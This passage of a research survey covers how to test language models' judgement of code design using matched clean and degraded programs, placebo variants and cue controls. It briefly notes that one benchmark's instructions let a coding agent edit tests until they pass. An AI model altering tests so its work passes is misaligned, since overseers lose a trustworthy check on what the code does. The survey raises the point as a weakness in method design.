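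*Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a single difference in behavior proves two programs are not equivalent, while finding no difference in a finite number of tests is weaker evidence that they are. A mathematical proof would cover every input, but no general procedure can decide whether two arbitrary programs are equivalent. Small classes with simple edits are the safest material because a careful reader can check the whole change as well as run the code.

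### SmellBench: letting a model plant the flaw

Fixed rules work well for a few simple flaws. In *SmellBench*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2026) had a model plant more complicated ones. They wanted to test how well coding agents (models that can read and edit files by themselves) repair bad code, but the process also produces clean and flawed versions of the same program.

The code came from source files of more than 500 lines in seven popular Python projects, including pandas and NumPy. An agent searched these files for places where a given smell would fit naturally and proposed five, with no more than two from any one file. The agent then edited the code to introduce the smell. All the published cases came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

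Next, Lin and colleagues ran up to ten relevant tests for each affected method. If any failed, the agent received the error messages and tried to repair the program while keeping the smell. They discarded cases that failed again or had no relevant tests. This left 294 cases covering seven smells, with an average of 232 changed lines across about four files.

For example, in click, a library for building command-line programs, the agent added a line that made the parser keep its internal state after it finished. A different class could then use that state, which created Feature Envy. The line looks harmless by itself, and a reader has to follow the connection between two files to see the problem.

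The instructions for the repair step require the agent to keep the smell, but they also allow it to "Adjust test-related code if needed". If the agent edits a test until it passes, the result no longer shows that the program behaves as before. *Understanding the Energy Impact of Software Refactoring* (2026) applied stricter checks to the real refactorings it collected. Both versions had to compile, and the tests had to be the same before and after and exercise the changed code. People then read the changes. Experimenters who use a model to plant flaws should lock the test files.

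SmellBench also checks behaviour more carefully than design. Its validation stage has no independent test of whether the code got worse. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the original projects, which serve as the "clean" half of each pair, may already contain smells such as oversized classes.

### Rules, models or old commits

Pairs can also come from a project's history. When a programmer improves a design, the earlier version can serve as the degraded variant. But programmers usually refactor while adding features or fixing bugs, so the two versions often do different things.

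In *SWE-Refactor*, Xu, Yang and Chen (2026) used automatic tools to find commits (recorded changes) that contained only refactoring. They then compiled the code, ran the tests and dropped any case where no test reached the changed code. This produced 1,099 refactorings from 18 Java projects. They read 200 of them and found no unrelated changes.

The older version is not always the worse one, so commit order alone is not enough to determine which design is better. The collection includes 441 cases in which a programmer moved part of a method into a new method, and 71 in which a programmer merged a method back into its caller. Either change can be an improvement, depending on the code.

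Old commits can also be hard to run. In *Refactoring with LLMs*, Chen Kuang Piao, Paul and colleagues (2025) started with 145 confirmed refactorings but could compile both versions of only 35. They repeated their tests five times in case some passed or failed at random.

| How the variant is made | Control over the flaw | Realism | Has the judge seen the code in training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | High, because the edit is the same every time | Often low | Perhaps the base design, but not the variant |
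| A model plants the flaw | Moderate, because the model may change other things too | Higher, though the cases can resemble one another | Perhaps the base design, but not the variant |
| Reversed commits | Low, because the original programmer chose the change | High | Perhaps both versions |

A test can be misleading if its design flaws are unrealistic. *Deep Learning-based Software Engineering* (2024), a survey, warns that models trained on artificial smells may learn to recognise only artificial smells. Training on real examples of Feature Envy instead significantly improved detection. A coding assistant has had much broader training, but it may similarly spot code about films in an order processor and still miss the untidiness that builds up in real projects.

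Memorised code is a bigger problem for matched pairs than for other tests. Saad and colleagues and Lin and colleagues both count it as an advantage that their flawed code is new. But their base designs come from popular public projects, which a model has probably seen many times in training, so it may prefer the base design because it is familiar. Textbook examples carry a similar risk. Chen Kuang Piao and colleagues took some of their pairs from Fowler's refactoring catalogue and note that models may have been trained on it.

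The cleanest solution is to write new base designs for the experiment. It takes less work to rename and rearrange the public code in both versions, so that neither matches anything the model is likely to have memorised.

Applying fixed rules to newly written classes seems the best choice for a first experiment. The resulting flaws are somewhat less realistic, but the experimenter knows exactly what changed. Reversed commits are more useful afterwards, to check whether the results carry over to flaws that programmers produced themselves.

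### Small flaws and serious ones

Most judges will notice a class with ten unrelated jobs. A test that contains only such classes cannot distinguish a good judge from a mediocre one, so the variants should range from slightly to severely flawed.

Saad and colleagues varied the severity of low cohesion by taking methods from between one and nine unrelated classes. For coupling, they kept the flaw the same but made it harder to find by increasing the share of unrelated classes in the code shown from 10% to 90%.

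SmellBench combines the two. In an easy case of Feature Envy, one method openly uses another class's data, and the code spans two files. A medium case spreads the problem over at least three files and hides it behind intermediate steps. A hard case spans at least four files, makes the dependency look like a deliberate design choice and includes at least one false lead. If a judge misses a hard case, the experimenter cannot tell whether the judge failed to find the flaw or did not consider it a flaw.

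A nested series of variants separates how severe a design flaw is from how well it is hidden. In the base design, separate classes process orders, format invoices, send e-mails and calculate discounts. The mildest variant moves invoice formatting into `OrderProcessor`. The next also moves e-mail sending there, and the most severe adds discount calculation. Each variant has all the flaws of the one before, so their order of severity is fairly clear. Every version has the same functions, which keeps the total length roughly constant.

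In the additive model, the deduction *b* should grow along the series. A judge that lowers its score only for the last variant can detect low cohesion, but not in small amounts. The series does not show how much worse each variant is than the one before. Moving the e-mails might do far more damage than moving the invoices, and only people who maintain such code could tell whether it does.

### Did the design really get worse?

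Saad and colleagues describe their coupling variants as valid by construction, because replacing an injected dependency with a fixed one necessarily ties two classes together. This does increase coupling, but more coupling does not always make a design worse. In a 20-line script that will only use one payment company, a sensible reviewer might prefer the version that creates its own card service. The experimenter therefore needs evidence that the change made the design of that particular program worse.

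In *SACS*, Zhang and Kishi (2026) produced smelly Java code by rule, for instance by pasting the contents of one method into another to make a long one. Automatic edits do not always produce a real smell, so they used a software metric, size, to decide which results needed review. They accepted a merged method automatically if it was longer than 30 lines and sent shorter ones to experienced developers.

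Size is a reasonable guide to long methods, but other smells are harder to measure. For Feature Envy, Zhang and Kishi counted how often a method used the data or methods of other classes. Envious methods typically scored between 2 and 5 and normal ones between 0 and 5, so a score of 3 is almost no help in telling whether a method has the smell.

Metrics can also disagree. *REFINE* (2026) used language models to remove code smells. The number of smells fell, but measures of cohesion, testability and maintainability did not improve uniformly. Similarly, planting a smell could leave every other measure unchanged. At least one metric should be independent of the rule that created the variant. For example, if the rule adds a separate piece to a class, counting the pieces afterward only confirms that the edit worked.

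Experienced developers are the better check, provided that several judge each pair. *Investigating The Smells of LLM Generated Code* (2025) cites earlier research in which people rarely agreed on code smells. Zhang and Kishi had three developers label their doubtful cases but lacked the time to have them check one another's labels.

The developers should not know which version was altered. They see both in random order and choose the better design. Asking them to find the planted flaw would reveal that there is one.

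Suppose five developers judge each pair, and the experimenter keeps the pair only if at least four prefer the base design. If there were no real difference and all five guessed, the pair would have a 6/32 chance of passing, or about 19%. Requiring all five to agree on the base design lowers this to 1/32, or about 3%.

A strict rule that keeps only the pairs on which every developer agrees will leave mostly obvious ones. The experimenter can keep the disputed pairs in a separate group. If a model disagrees with the developers on a unanimous pair, its choice is probably a mistake, but disagreement on a disputed pair may only reflect a different preference.

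### Removing the clues

A judge might identify the degraded variant without considering its design. In the example published by Saad and colleagues, a comment above the original constructor reads "Dependency injection via constructor", so a model could find the better version by reading that line. Before showing their coupling examples to models, they removed all comments and the contents of every method except the constructors.

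Removing that much code can also remove evidence of the design flaw. If the method bodies were removed, the mixed `OrderProcessor` would still have film methods with suspicious names, but a judge could no longer see that they share no data with `process`. In a matched pair, it is usually better to keep the code and make the comments equally informative in both versions.

Names need similar care. Saad and colleagues gave each mixed class a neutral random name, such as `GeneratedClass1a2b3c4d`, so that the name would not reveal the class's original purpose. They also shuffled the order of the methods and balanced the length of their prompts. In a matched pair, if only the degraded half had a random name, an assistant could identify that half by its name alone.

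Length can be a very strong clue to which version is worse. Zhang and Kishi automatically accepted original methods as clean if they had fewer than 15 lines, and merged methods as smelly if they had more than 30. A program could label all of these correctly just by counting lines. This is partly unavoidable when the smell is excessive length, but it would invalidate a test of coupling.

If a model creates a variant by rewriting part of a design that a person wrote, the judge may react to the difference in style. To reduce this difference, the same model can also rewrite the base design without making it worse. A placebo variant can show whether surface changes alone affect the verdict.

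The experimenter can check for remaining clues with a simple classifier that uses only surface features, such as the number of lines, the length of names and the number of comments. The experimenter trains it on some of the pairs and tests whether it can identify the degraded version in the rest. If it is right much more than half the time, a judge could do well on the test without understanding design, and the pairs need more work.

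## How can we tell that a model prefers the better design for the right reason?

A model can pick the base design in most matched pairs for reasons other than its quality. The base design may be shorter, have better comments, follow a more familiar convention or appear in the model's training data. A classifier that uses only surface features can show that such clues exist, but not whether a particular model relies on them. To test this, the experimenter changes the surface features while keeping the design the same, or makes them favour the worse design.

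### How far surface changes move a verdict

In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) measured how models' judgments of code shift when the code is changed in ways that don't affect what it does. They collected 200 programming-contest problems in each of five languages (C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go), with one correct and one incorrect solution per problem, and removed all comments from the solutions. Six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judged whether each solution was correct before and after each of six changes. The table gives the average size of the shift in accuracy, in percentage points, across all models, languages and solutions.

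| Change to the code | Average shift | Usual effect on the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A comment reading "correct code" | about 16 | More often "correct" |
| Two or three comments that misdescribe the task | 15.3 | More often "incorrect" |
| A comment saying that a beginner wrote the code | 5.6 | More often "incorrect" |
| Variable names replaced with 24 random letters | 4.3 | More often "correct" |
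| An added function that the program never uses | 3.1 | No clear direction |
| A comment saying that an expert wrote the code | about 2 | Weak, and different between models |

The programming language made little difference, with average shifts between 7.4 points for C++ and 8.0 for Python. Larger models were not reliably more resistant to misleading comments, which shifted GPT-4o by 20.8 points on average and the smaller GPT-4o-mini by 16.1.

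Most of this was a change in leniency. On Python, GPT-4o accepted 84.7% of correct solutions and rejected 63.1% of incorrect ones. With the "correct code" comment, it accepted 92.2% and rejected 51.0%, so its average accuracy fell only from 73.9% to 71.6%. The effect would largely cancel if both halves of a matched pair carried the same comment, but if only one did, the shift could easily be mistaken for a design preference.

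Moon and colleagues looked more closely at two of the changes, using Gemini 2.0 Flash on Python. Random variable names of two or more letters made the model judge both correct and incorrect programs more favourably, and longer names had a stronger effect. Human readers would probably find such names harder to follow. Adding eight unused functions made the code between five and six times as long. With these functions added, the model accepted 89% of correct programs, up from 80%, and rejected 47% of incorrect ones, down from 64%. Moon and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of apparent complexity from that of length here.

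In one attempted remedy, again with Gemini on Python, the model first wrote test cases and then reasoned through the code with them, without running anything. The average shift fell from 5.2 to 4.2 points on correct programs and from 8.4 to 4.1 on incorrect ones. Misleading comments did much less harm, but the "correct code" comment still raised acceptance of correct programs by 8 points. The remedy also lowered accuracy on unaltered programs from 71.6% to about 67%.

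All these verdicts concern correctness, which has a definite answer. Judgements of design may be easier to sway because the evidence is less decisive. *Bias in the Loop* offers some indirect support for this, reporting that a note describing the correct program as an extended, highly detailed response lowered a GPT judge's accuracy by 8 points on easy problems and 14 on hard ones.

Newer models seem more robust, though not completely. *TREAT* (2025) found that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro handled behaviour-preserving changes much better than models that answer without reasoning first, such as GPT-4o, which lost more than 20% of its performance on average. Misleading comments reduced performance most. But *TREAT* measured performance on coding tasks, and a model that can solve a problem despite a misleading comment might still rate the code lower because of it.

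In *Style, Not Self*, Barkhordar and Thapa (2026) come closer to testing judgements of quality. They showed models two solutions and asked which was better, telling them to disregard comments and formatting. Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured its own solutions, but this preference disappeared after they removed comments, type hints and the original local variable names. Telling the model to ignore surface features had evidently not been enough.

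### Placebo variants

A placebo variant changes the text of the base code about as much as the degraded variant does, but leaves the design no better or worse. In one pair, the base design has separate `FilmCatalogue` and `OrderProcessor` classes and the degraded variant merges them. A suitable placebo keeps both classes and moves `FilmCatalogue` above `OrderProcessor` in the file. This moves about as many lines as the merger does and keeps every function in its original class. When the degraded variant introduces direct instantiation, which changes two lines, the placebo could rename the local variable `receipt` to `confirmation`, which changes three.

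Developers should check the placebos the same way as the degraded variants, without knowing which version is the original. Their choices should split about evenly. If most developers prefer `receipt`, the renaming has made the code slightly worse and is not a placebo.

Suppose a model compares 400 base designs with their degraded variants and picks the base design 80% of the time. It then compares the same base designs with their placebos and picks the base design 70% of the time. Design cannot explain the 70%, so the model must have some other reason to prefer untouched code. That reason probably also contributed to the 80%.

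The additive model gives a rough estimate of the flaw's own effect. With a standard deviation of 1 point in each score, picking the base design 80% of the time corresponds to an advantage of 1.19 points, and 70% corresponds to 0.74. If the preference for untouched code is equally strong in both comparisons, the flaw accounts for the difference of 0.45 points. With that advantage alone, the model would pick the base design about 62% of the time.

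A different assumption gives a similar answer. Perhaps the model notices the flaw in a share *s* of the pairs and always chooses correctly there, but otherwise follows its 70% preference for untouched code. Then

*s* + 0.7(1 − *s*) = 0.8

and *s* is one third. Without the surface preference, the model would guess in the other two thirds of the pairs and be right 67% of the time overall.

So the model probably responds to the flaw, but much less than you would think from the 80% figure. With 400 pairs in each comparison, the 10-point gap has a margin of error of about 6 points. With 100 pairs, the margin would be 12 points, and the same gap could appear even if the model ignored the flaw.

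The experimenter can check the estimate by showing the model the degraded variant beside the placebo. Both are edited, so neither has the advantage of being untouched. If the model picks the placebo 62–67% of the time, the result supports the estimate. If it picks the placebo only half the time, there is no sign that it detects the flaw.

If the model chose the base design and the placebo equally often, that would show that editing alone doesn't affect its choice. But it might still reject the degraded variant because of a surface cue, such as being longer than the other two or having fewer comments.

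### Matching the surface, then reversing it

The direct precaution is to match the two versions in length and in the number and usefulness of their comments. The experimenter can then work out how well a crude rule, such as "pick the longer version", would do on the same pairs. Barkhordar and Thapa calculated such a baseline when they tested whether models could recognise their own programs. GPT-5 recognised its own code 82% of the time against Grok 4 Fast's, but always choosing the longer program would have scored 97.5%, so the 82% does not by itself show self-knowledge.

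Their stripping procedure, which removes comments and type hints and renames local variables `v0`, `v1` and so on, is also useful for a second run. If a model still prefers the base design afterwards, those features can't be the reason. If the preference disappears, the result is harder to interpret, because clear names are part of good design and the procedure removes them. Stripping also leaves some clues to authorship, since a trained classifier could still tell most authors apart, even though the models' own answers had mostly fallen to chance.

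Reversed-cue pairs are more informative. The experimenter makes two copies of each pair, one with the better comments on the base design and one with the better comments on the degraded variant. The table shows how often three imagined judges would pick the base design.

| What the judge responds to | Better comments on the base design | Better comments on the degraded variant |
|---|---|---|
| Design only | 80% | 80% |
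| Comments only | 80% | 20% |
| Both | 90% | 66% |

An experimenter who used only the first kind of pair could not tell the first two judges apart and would rate the third above both. The second kind separates them, because a judge that follows the comments scores well below 50% on those pairs, while one that guesses stays at 50%.

*Bias in the Loop* found a real case close to the middle row, with cues in the prompt instead of the code. A small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, chose between a correct and a faulty program. A note in the prompt said that the first answer had a confident, constructive tone and the second a hesitant one. The model was right 93% of the time when the first program was correct and 8% of the time when it was faulty. Part of this gap comes from order, because the favourable note always went with the first program. Even without the note, the model was more accurate when the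 correct program came first (61% against 44%).

When a favourable note called the correct answer a refined revision, the accuracy of the study's GPT judge in comparing generated programs rose from 80% to 89%. The study never tested this judge with the note on the wrong answer, so the gain could be mistaken for better judgement.

A test can also give the worse design the conventional appearance. A model may have learned that good classes receive their dependencies through the constructor, and may check only the constructor's first line. A variant that accepts a payment service there but never uses it has the conventional first line and the worse design. However, a model may reject it only because the parameter is unused.

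### Code the model may remember

Placebos can also help show whether a model prefers the base design because it has seen that design before. The experimenter makes placebo variants of well-known public code and of newly written code. If a model prefers the untouched version 70% of the time for public code but only 50% of the time for new code, familiarity is the most likely explanation.

*Learned or Memorized?* (2026) describes changes that such tests can use, including renaming variables, reformatting and reordering functions. It also mentions restructuring modules, which would be a poor placebo here because it alters the design. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) cites work that applied a similar method to mathematics problems. Changing the names, numbers and phrasing lowered models' performance by up to 10%, although the structure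 of the problems stayed the same.

Newly written code avoids most of the problem, as long as the model being tested doesn't write it. A model may favour code in its own style, as Claude Haiku did, even when the program is new.

### When developers disagree

These controls show what a model responds to. They don't establish that the base design is better, and developers often disagree about that.

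*Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) studied choices that programmers had made between two suggestions from coding models. The paper applied its method, TRACE, to about 500 choices in each of three settings: completing code as the programmer types, editing code on request, and answering questions in a chat. Three engineers reviewed 30 examples from each setting. Their majority choice matched the original user's choice in 83.3% of completions, 66.7% of edits and 70.0% of chats.

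A judge that agreed perfectly with the engineers would therefore have seemed wrong on a third of the edits. The figures are imprecise, though, because there were only 30 examples. The result for edits, 20 out of 30, is compatible with a true rate of about 49% to 81%, so it doesn't rule out chance agreement.

The 13 automated judges did worse. Even after Mittal and colleagues discarded answers that changed with the order of presentation, the best judge in each setting was only 6 to 18 points above chance.

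To find out why, Mittal and colleagues used a language model and the engineers' written reasons to draw up a list of criteria, such as clarity and error handling. Another model marked which suggestion in each pair did better on each criterion. They then fitted one statistical model to the users' choices and another to each judge's, and compared the weights that the criteria received. Eight criteria differed significantly, including these five:

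- For completions, judges gave too much weight to whether the code matched the expected logic, and too little to whether it was explicit and clear.
- For edits, they again gave too little weight to clarity.
- In chats, they put too much weight on explanations of the code and too little on details specific to the user's problem.

In one example, a programmer needed code to count, for each day, how many consecutive earlier days had a share price no higher than that day's. One suggestion handled every day in a single loop. The other wrote out the answer for the first day separately and began its loop at the second. The user chose the more explicit version, while five of the eight judges whose answers stayed the same when the suggestions were swapped preferred the single loop, and neither choice is clearly a mistake.

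GPT-5 showed both of the differences found for completions. Claude Sonnet 4 differed detectably from users on only one criterion, responsiveness to feedback in chats. Modularity is the criterion closest to the flaws discussed here, and in edits and chats only one judge, Skywork Critic, gave it a detectably different weight than users did.

Experts also disagree when both programs work and differ mainly in style. For *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026), Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues built 2,944 pairs of Python programs that differed in commenting, modularity, readability or computational complexity. Three experts from a group of 73 rated each pair on a six-point scale, from strongly preferring one version to strongly preferring the other. Two experts' ratings of the same pair differed by 1.74 points on average, and by 1.93 for pairs that differed in commenting.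 Ratings chosen at random would differ by 1.94 on average.

### Does a planted flaw settle the matter?

Arguably, no design is best in every context. The 25 software engineers whom Mokhova and colleagues surveyed reported that the importance of all four qualities depends on the project and its requirements. Mittal and colleagues suggest that clarity may depend on a team's conventions, which a judge can't see in a short piece of code. A model that prefers the degraded variant may therefore be assuming a different project. Mokhova and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-5 mini, which sometimes assumed facts that the task did not mention. But it also sometimes judged complexity by irrelevant features such as comments, so different assumptions about the project don't explain every disagreement.

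But matched pairs need not contain such trade-offs. Mokhova and colleagues measured modularity as the number of functions and modules per line of code, and more is not always better. Experts comparing their pairs were choosing how much of a quality they liked. In a pair with one planted flaw, one version can have a clear disadvantage with no compensating benefit. If the flaw is keeping film directors in an order processor, for example, probably no project would benefit from it.

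This reply works better for some flaws than for others. Direct instantiation can be sensible in a small script because the caller has less to set up. The experimenter can add the missing context to the request, for example by saying that the shop will soon accept bank transfers. The experimenter can also show the same pair with the opposite context, a script that somebody will run once and delete. A judge that understands the trade-off should then prefer the base design less strongly, while one that has only learned to approve of dependency injection should not.

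A test restricted to clear flaws measures only whether a model notices plain mistakes. A model could do well on it and still give poor advice on the trade-offs that experienced developers argue about.

We can compare designs without relying on opinion by testing whether the next change to the code succeeds. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, prepared human and AI versions of the same functions, checked that both passed the existing tests, and asked the same coding agent to make the same change to each. They started from 1,377 tasks and tested four models. Success rates were usually lower on the AI-written versions, by up to 13.1 percentage points. In the 454 cases where the change succeeded on only one version, that version was the human one 64% of the time.

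The same approach would work for a matched pair. An agent could try many times to add bank transfers to each version of `OrderProcessor`, and the experimenter could compare how often it succeeded. The result would show which version is easier for that agent to change, though people may find the other version easier.

It could also mislead if the two versions behave differently in ways the tests miss. Patel and colleagues found that standard measures of maintainability mostly did not explain their results, while differences in input validation and error handling were among the clearest predictors. Those are partly differences in what a program does. Before attributing a result to design, an experimenter would have to make sure that both versions treat bad input the same way.

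## How well do models notice worse design under neutral instructions?

A neutral request doesn't push a model to be kind, but it can still reveal which flaw to look for. When asked "Is this class tied to one payment company?", the model only has to confirm or deny a possible flaw, while "Review this design" requires it to find the flaw itself. In published experiments, models do much better when the question names the flaw.

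### Confirming a flaw and finding one

Saad and colleagues varied the amount of help while keeping the kind of flaw the same. They tested three models that DeepSeek released in January 2025, with 14, 32 and 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training). Each model read code into which fixed rules had introduced tight coupling or low cohesion, with one of three levels of guidance:

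- **Verification.** The prompt listed pairs of classes and asked whether each pair was tightly coupled. For cohesion, it asked whether two methods served the same responsibility.
- **Guided generation.** The prompt named one class or method, and the model had to list everything coupled to that class or sharing that method's responsibility.
- **Open-ended generation.** The model saw only the code. It had to list every tightly coupled pair, or sort all the methods into groups by responsibility.

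Most of the scores are F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of a model's flags that are right) with recall (the share of real cases that it flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the code contains ten coupled pairs. A model that flags eight pairs and is right about six has a precision of 0.75, a recall of 0.6 and an F1 of 0.67.

Saad and colleagues used the adjusted Rand index to score how well models sorted methods into groups. The index measures how often the model's grouping and the correct one agree on whether a pair of methods belongs together, corrected for agreement by chance. Identical groupings score 1, and random ones score about 0.

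The table gives the results with few distractions. The coupling figures are averages over the three ways of planting the flaw.

| Task | Measure | 14B | 32B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coupling, verification | F1 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Coupling, guided | F1 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Coupling, open-ended | F1 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Cohesion, verification | F1 | 0.799 | 0.805 | 0.825 |
| Cohesion, guided | F1 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
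| Cohesion, open-ended | Adjusted Rand index | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.43 |

Larger models were clearly better at confirming coupling but hardly any better at finding it.

Unrelated code made the search harder still. When the share of unrelated classes in the prompt rose from 10% to 90%, the 70B model's open-ended score on coupling fell from about 0.6 to 0.27. Part of this fall comes from the number of pairs to judge, because 20 classes form 190 pairs and each is another chance for a false alarm. But the models also seem to have searched less thoroughly. At the 90% level, the 70B model mentioned only about 61% of the classes in its written reasoning, whereas models given more guidance usually mentioned over 90%. The written reasoning may not show everything the model considered, but it is consistent with the drop in the score.

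Performance on cohesion was more stable when the prompt pointed to particular methods. The 70B model's verification score was 0.825 when a class contained methods from one unrelated class and 0.827 when it contained methods from nine. This stability is unsurprising, because a question about two methods gets no harder when unrelated methods are added to the class. In the open-ended task, the same model's adjusted Rand index fell from 0.44 to 0.25.

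These tasks test whether a model notices a relationship in the code, not whether it judges that relationship to be bad. A model could correctly report that `OrderProcessor` and `CardPaymentService` are tightly coupled and still call the design excellent.

### When a high score means little

*Beyond Strict Rules* (Souza, Santana and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could recognize nine code smells in 30 real Java projects. Each prompt named a smell and asked four guiding questions, mostly drawn from a textbook. The models were GPT-5 mini (August 2025), Llama 3.3 (December 2024), Qwen2.5-Coder (November 2024) and the 32B DeepSeek model. The correct answers came from 76 final-year computer science students, who rated 268 candidates, with at least two students rating each.

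The students considered 25 of the 30 Long Method candidates smelly, so a program that always answered "yes" would have a recall of 1, a precision of 0.83 and an F1 of 0.91. None of the models had an F1 that high, although Souza and colleagues conclude that the models do well on structurally simple smells such as Long Method. The last column of the table gives the always-"yes" baseline for each smell.

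| Smell | Real cases | Best model's F1 | GPT-5 mini's F1 | F1 for always answering "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Class | 17 of 29 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Large Class | 20 of 30 | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Intensive Coupling | 19 of 30 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| Long Method | 25 of 30 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Dispersed Coupling | 18 of 30 | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| Feature Envy | 16 of 29 | 0.71 | 0.11 | 0.71 |
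| Long Parameter List | 16 of 30 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Shotgun Surgery | 16 of 30 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Refused Bequest | 10 of 30 | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.50 |

At least one model clearly beat the program that always says "yes" on each of the first three smells, but none did on the rest. This doesn't prove that the models lacked sensitivity on the rest, because F1 doesn't count clean code that was correctly passed. It does mean that an F1 of 0.87 can be poor evidence of judgement when most of the samples are bad.

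GPT-5 mini had the opposite problem on Feature Envy, where it missed 15 of the 16 real cases. The published precision and recall, whose labels appear to be swapped, fit only if the model flagged two of the 29 samples and was right about one. The prompt applied no social pressure to be lenient, but the model may still have flagged code only when the evidence was strong.

### Do models respond more to wording than to structure?

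Simões and Venson (2025), in *Measuring how changes in code readability attributes affect code quality evaluation*, came closer to a matched-pair test by having models score several versions of the same code. They took 12 classes from OpenJDK, the open-source version of Java, and made three altered versions:

- one with the comments removed
- one with variables and methods renamed after vegetables and spices, such as `potato` and `rosemary`
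- one with the smells repaired, as far as possible, that a widely used code checker called SonarQube had found.

The prompt asked for a readability score from 0 to 100. It described the judge as a senior engineer assessing the code before a business deal, and it said nothing to encourage kindness. Nine models scored every version ten times:

- GPT-4o (May 2024) and GPT-4o-mini (July 2024)
- Llama 3.1 in two sizes (July 2024)
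- Claude 3.5 Haiku (2024) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025)
- DeepSeek V3 (December 2024)
- Gemini 2.0 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash (February 2025).

There are 108 combinations of model and class, and averaging the published changes across them gives these results:

| Change to the code | Average change in score | Scores that fell | Scores that rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments removed | −3% | about 40 | 9 |
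| Names replaced | −26% | 96 | 0 |
| Smells repaired | +0.4% | 14 | 16 |

The models reacted very differently to the vegetable names. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lowered its scores by 54% on average, and GPT-4o-mini by only 10%. SonarQube reported no change. Scores from an older readability classifier that Simões and Venson used for comparison changed by less than 3% on ten of the 12 classes. Most of the language models evidently responded to the meaning of names in a way these tools did not.

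Repairing the smells had no clear effect on the scores. Three of the 12 classes had no smells, so their code stayed the same and they serve as an accidental control. Seven of the 27 average scores for these classes changed (26%), compared with 23 of the 81 for the repaired classes (28%).

GPT-4o-mini's score fell by 11.8% in one of the accidental changes. Models often gave the same score in all ten runs of a batch, so variation within a batch understated how much scores could drift between batches. A matched-pair experiment should mix the two versions within each batch instead of scoring all the base designs first.

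The comparison is lopsided, so it is weak evidence that models judge wording and ignore structure. The renaming changed names throughout each class, while many of the repairs were small. SonarQube had already given every original class its top maintainability grade. All nine models also rated every original class as readable, which left more room for scores to fall than to rise. And the prompt asked about readability, so marking down a variable called `potato` is a correct response.

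The models' explanations don't settle the matter. Praise for the code's structure fell from 1,030 mentions to 599 after the renaming, although the structure had not changed. Complaints about structure also fell, from 125 to 74. The prompt limited each explanation to 450 characters, so both may have fallen because complaints about names left less room for anything else.

A fairer comparison would pair a change of wording with a structural change that developers consider equally harmful. Names can also suggest a particular answer. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) argues that a drop in performance alone doesn't show how names affect a model, because the altered code may just look unfamiliar. It therefore tests whether misleading names shift a model's answers toward what the names suggest.

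The same idea would work for the `OrderProcessor` that also stores film directors. An experimenter could rename `add_film` and `films_by` to sound like order processing, without changing which methods share data. If a model flagged the class before the renaming but not after, it had probably relied on the names.

### Checking code against a stated decision

Naming the rule also helps with whole projects. A team can record a design choice and the reasons for it in a short document called an architectural decision record. The shop's team might record that every class must receive its payment service from outside, a rule the degraded `OrderProcessor` would violate.

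*Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Decision Violations* (Su, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) collected 980 such records from 109 projects. The study gave four small open models each decision and the five pieces of code that a search tool ranked most relevant. Marco-o1 (November 2024) classified the code as complying with the decision, violating it or not providing enough information to tell. Mistral-Nemo (July 2024), Qwen3-14B (April 2025) and Llama 3.1 8B (July 2024) then reviewed its answers and gave their own.

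Human experts checked 305 cases. Accuracy ranged from 83% for Llama to 91% for Marco-o1, and F1 for violations ranged from 0.76 for Mistral-Nemo to 0.90 for Marco-o1. Decisions about infrastructure and deployment accounted for 39 of the 92 cases that Su and colleagues examined for errors, often because the relevant facts were not in the code.

These figures probably overstate how well the models did. The three reviewing models saw Marco-o1's answer before giving their own, so they could score well by agreeing with it. The human checkers also saw the models' explanations. Under the instructions, a decision counted as violated if the five pieces of code showed no trace of it, even though the evidence might have been elsewhere in the project. Still, when given a rule, models with fewer than 15 billion parameters could often tell whether code followed it.

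### Finding the problem in a large code base

*CodeTaste* (Thillen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) measured the value of detailed instructions more directly. It used 100 large refactorings that programmers had made in open-source projects, each changing about 92 files on average. Coding agents worked on the original code in two conditions. With full instructions, an agent received a detailed description of the refactoring, averaging about 1,900 characters. In the open condition, it received only a general area to improve, described in about 38 characters.

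The alignment score is zero if an agent's changes break too many tests. Otherwise it is the share of automatic checks that the new code passes. The checks look for old patterns the programmers removed and new ones they introduced.

GPT-5.2 (December 2025) scored 69.6% when given full instructions and 7.9% when given only an area to improve. Asking it to write a plan before changing anything raised the second score to 15.1%. The score rose to 20.6% when it wrote several plans and another model, given the programmers' solution, chose the plan closest to that solution.

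The other agents, which used Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025), GPT-5.1 Codex Mini (November 2025), MiniMax M2.7 (2026) and Qwen3 Coder (July 2025), scored between 10.7% and 34.4% with full instructions. None exceeded 7.9% in the open condition without a plan.

Much of this gap may reflect legitimate differences of opinion. The score rewards only the refactoring that the original programmers chose, and another good programmer given the same 38 characters might well have chosen a different one, though Thillen and colleagues did not measure how well people would do. They also found plain failures when they read a sample of the agents' changes. Some agents focused on an obvious detail, such as a typo in a class name, and ignored the wider problem. Others added a workaround to avoid updating hundreds of import statements, the lines that load code from elsewhere.

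Records of what agents do in practice are consistent with this. *Agentic Refactoring* (2025) reports that removing duplicated code motivated 1.1% of agents' refactorings and 13.7% of people's, while making code reusable motivated 4.6% of agents' and 12.9% of people's. The agents did not necessarily miss these problems, since their tasks may have called for smaller changes.

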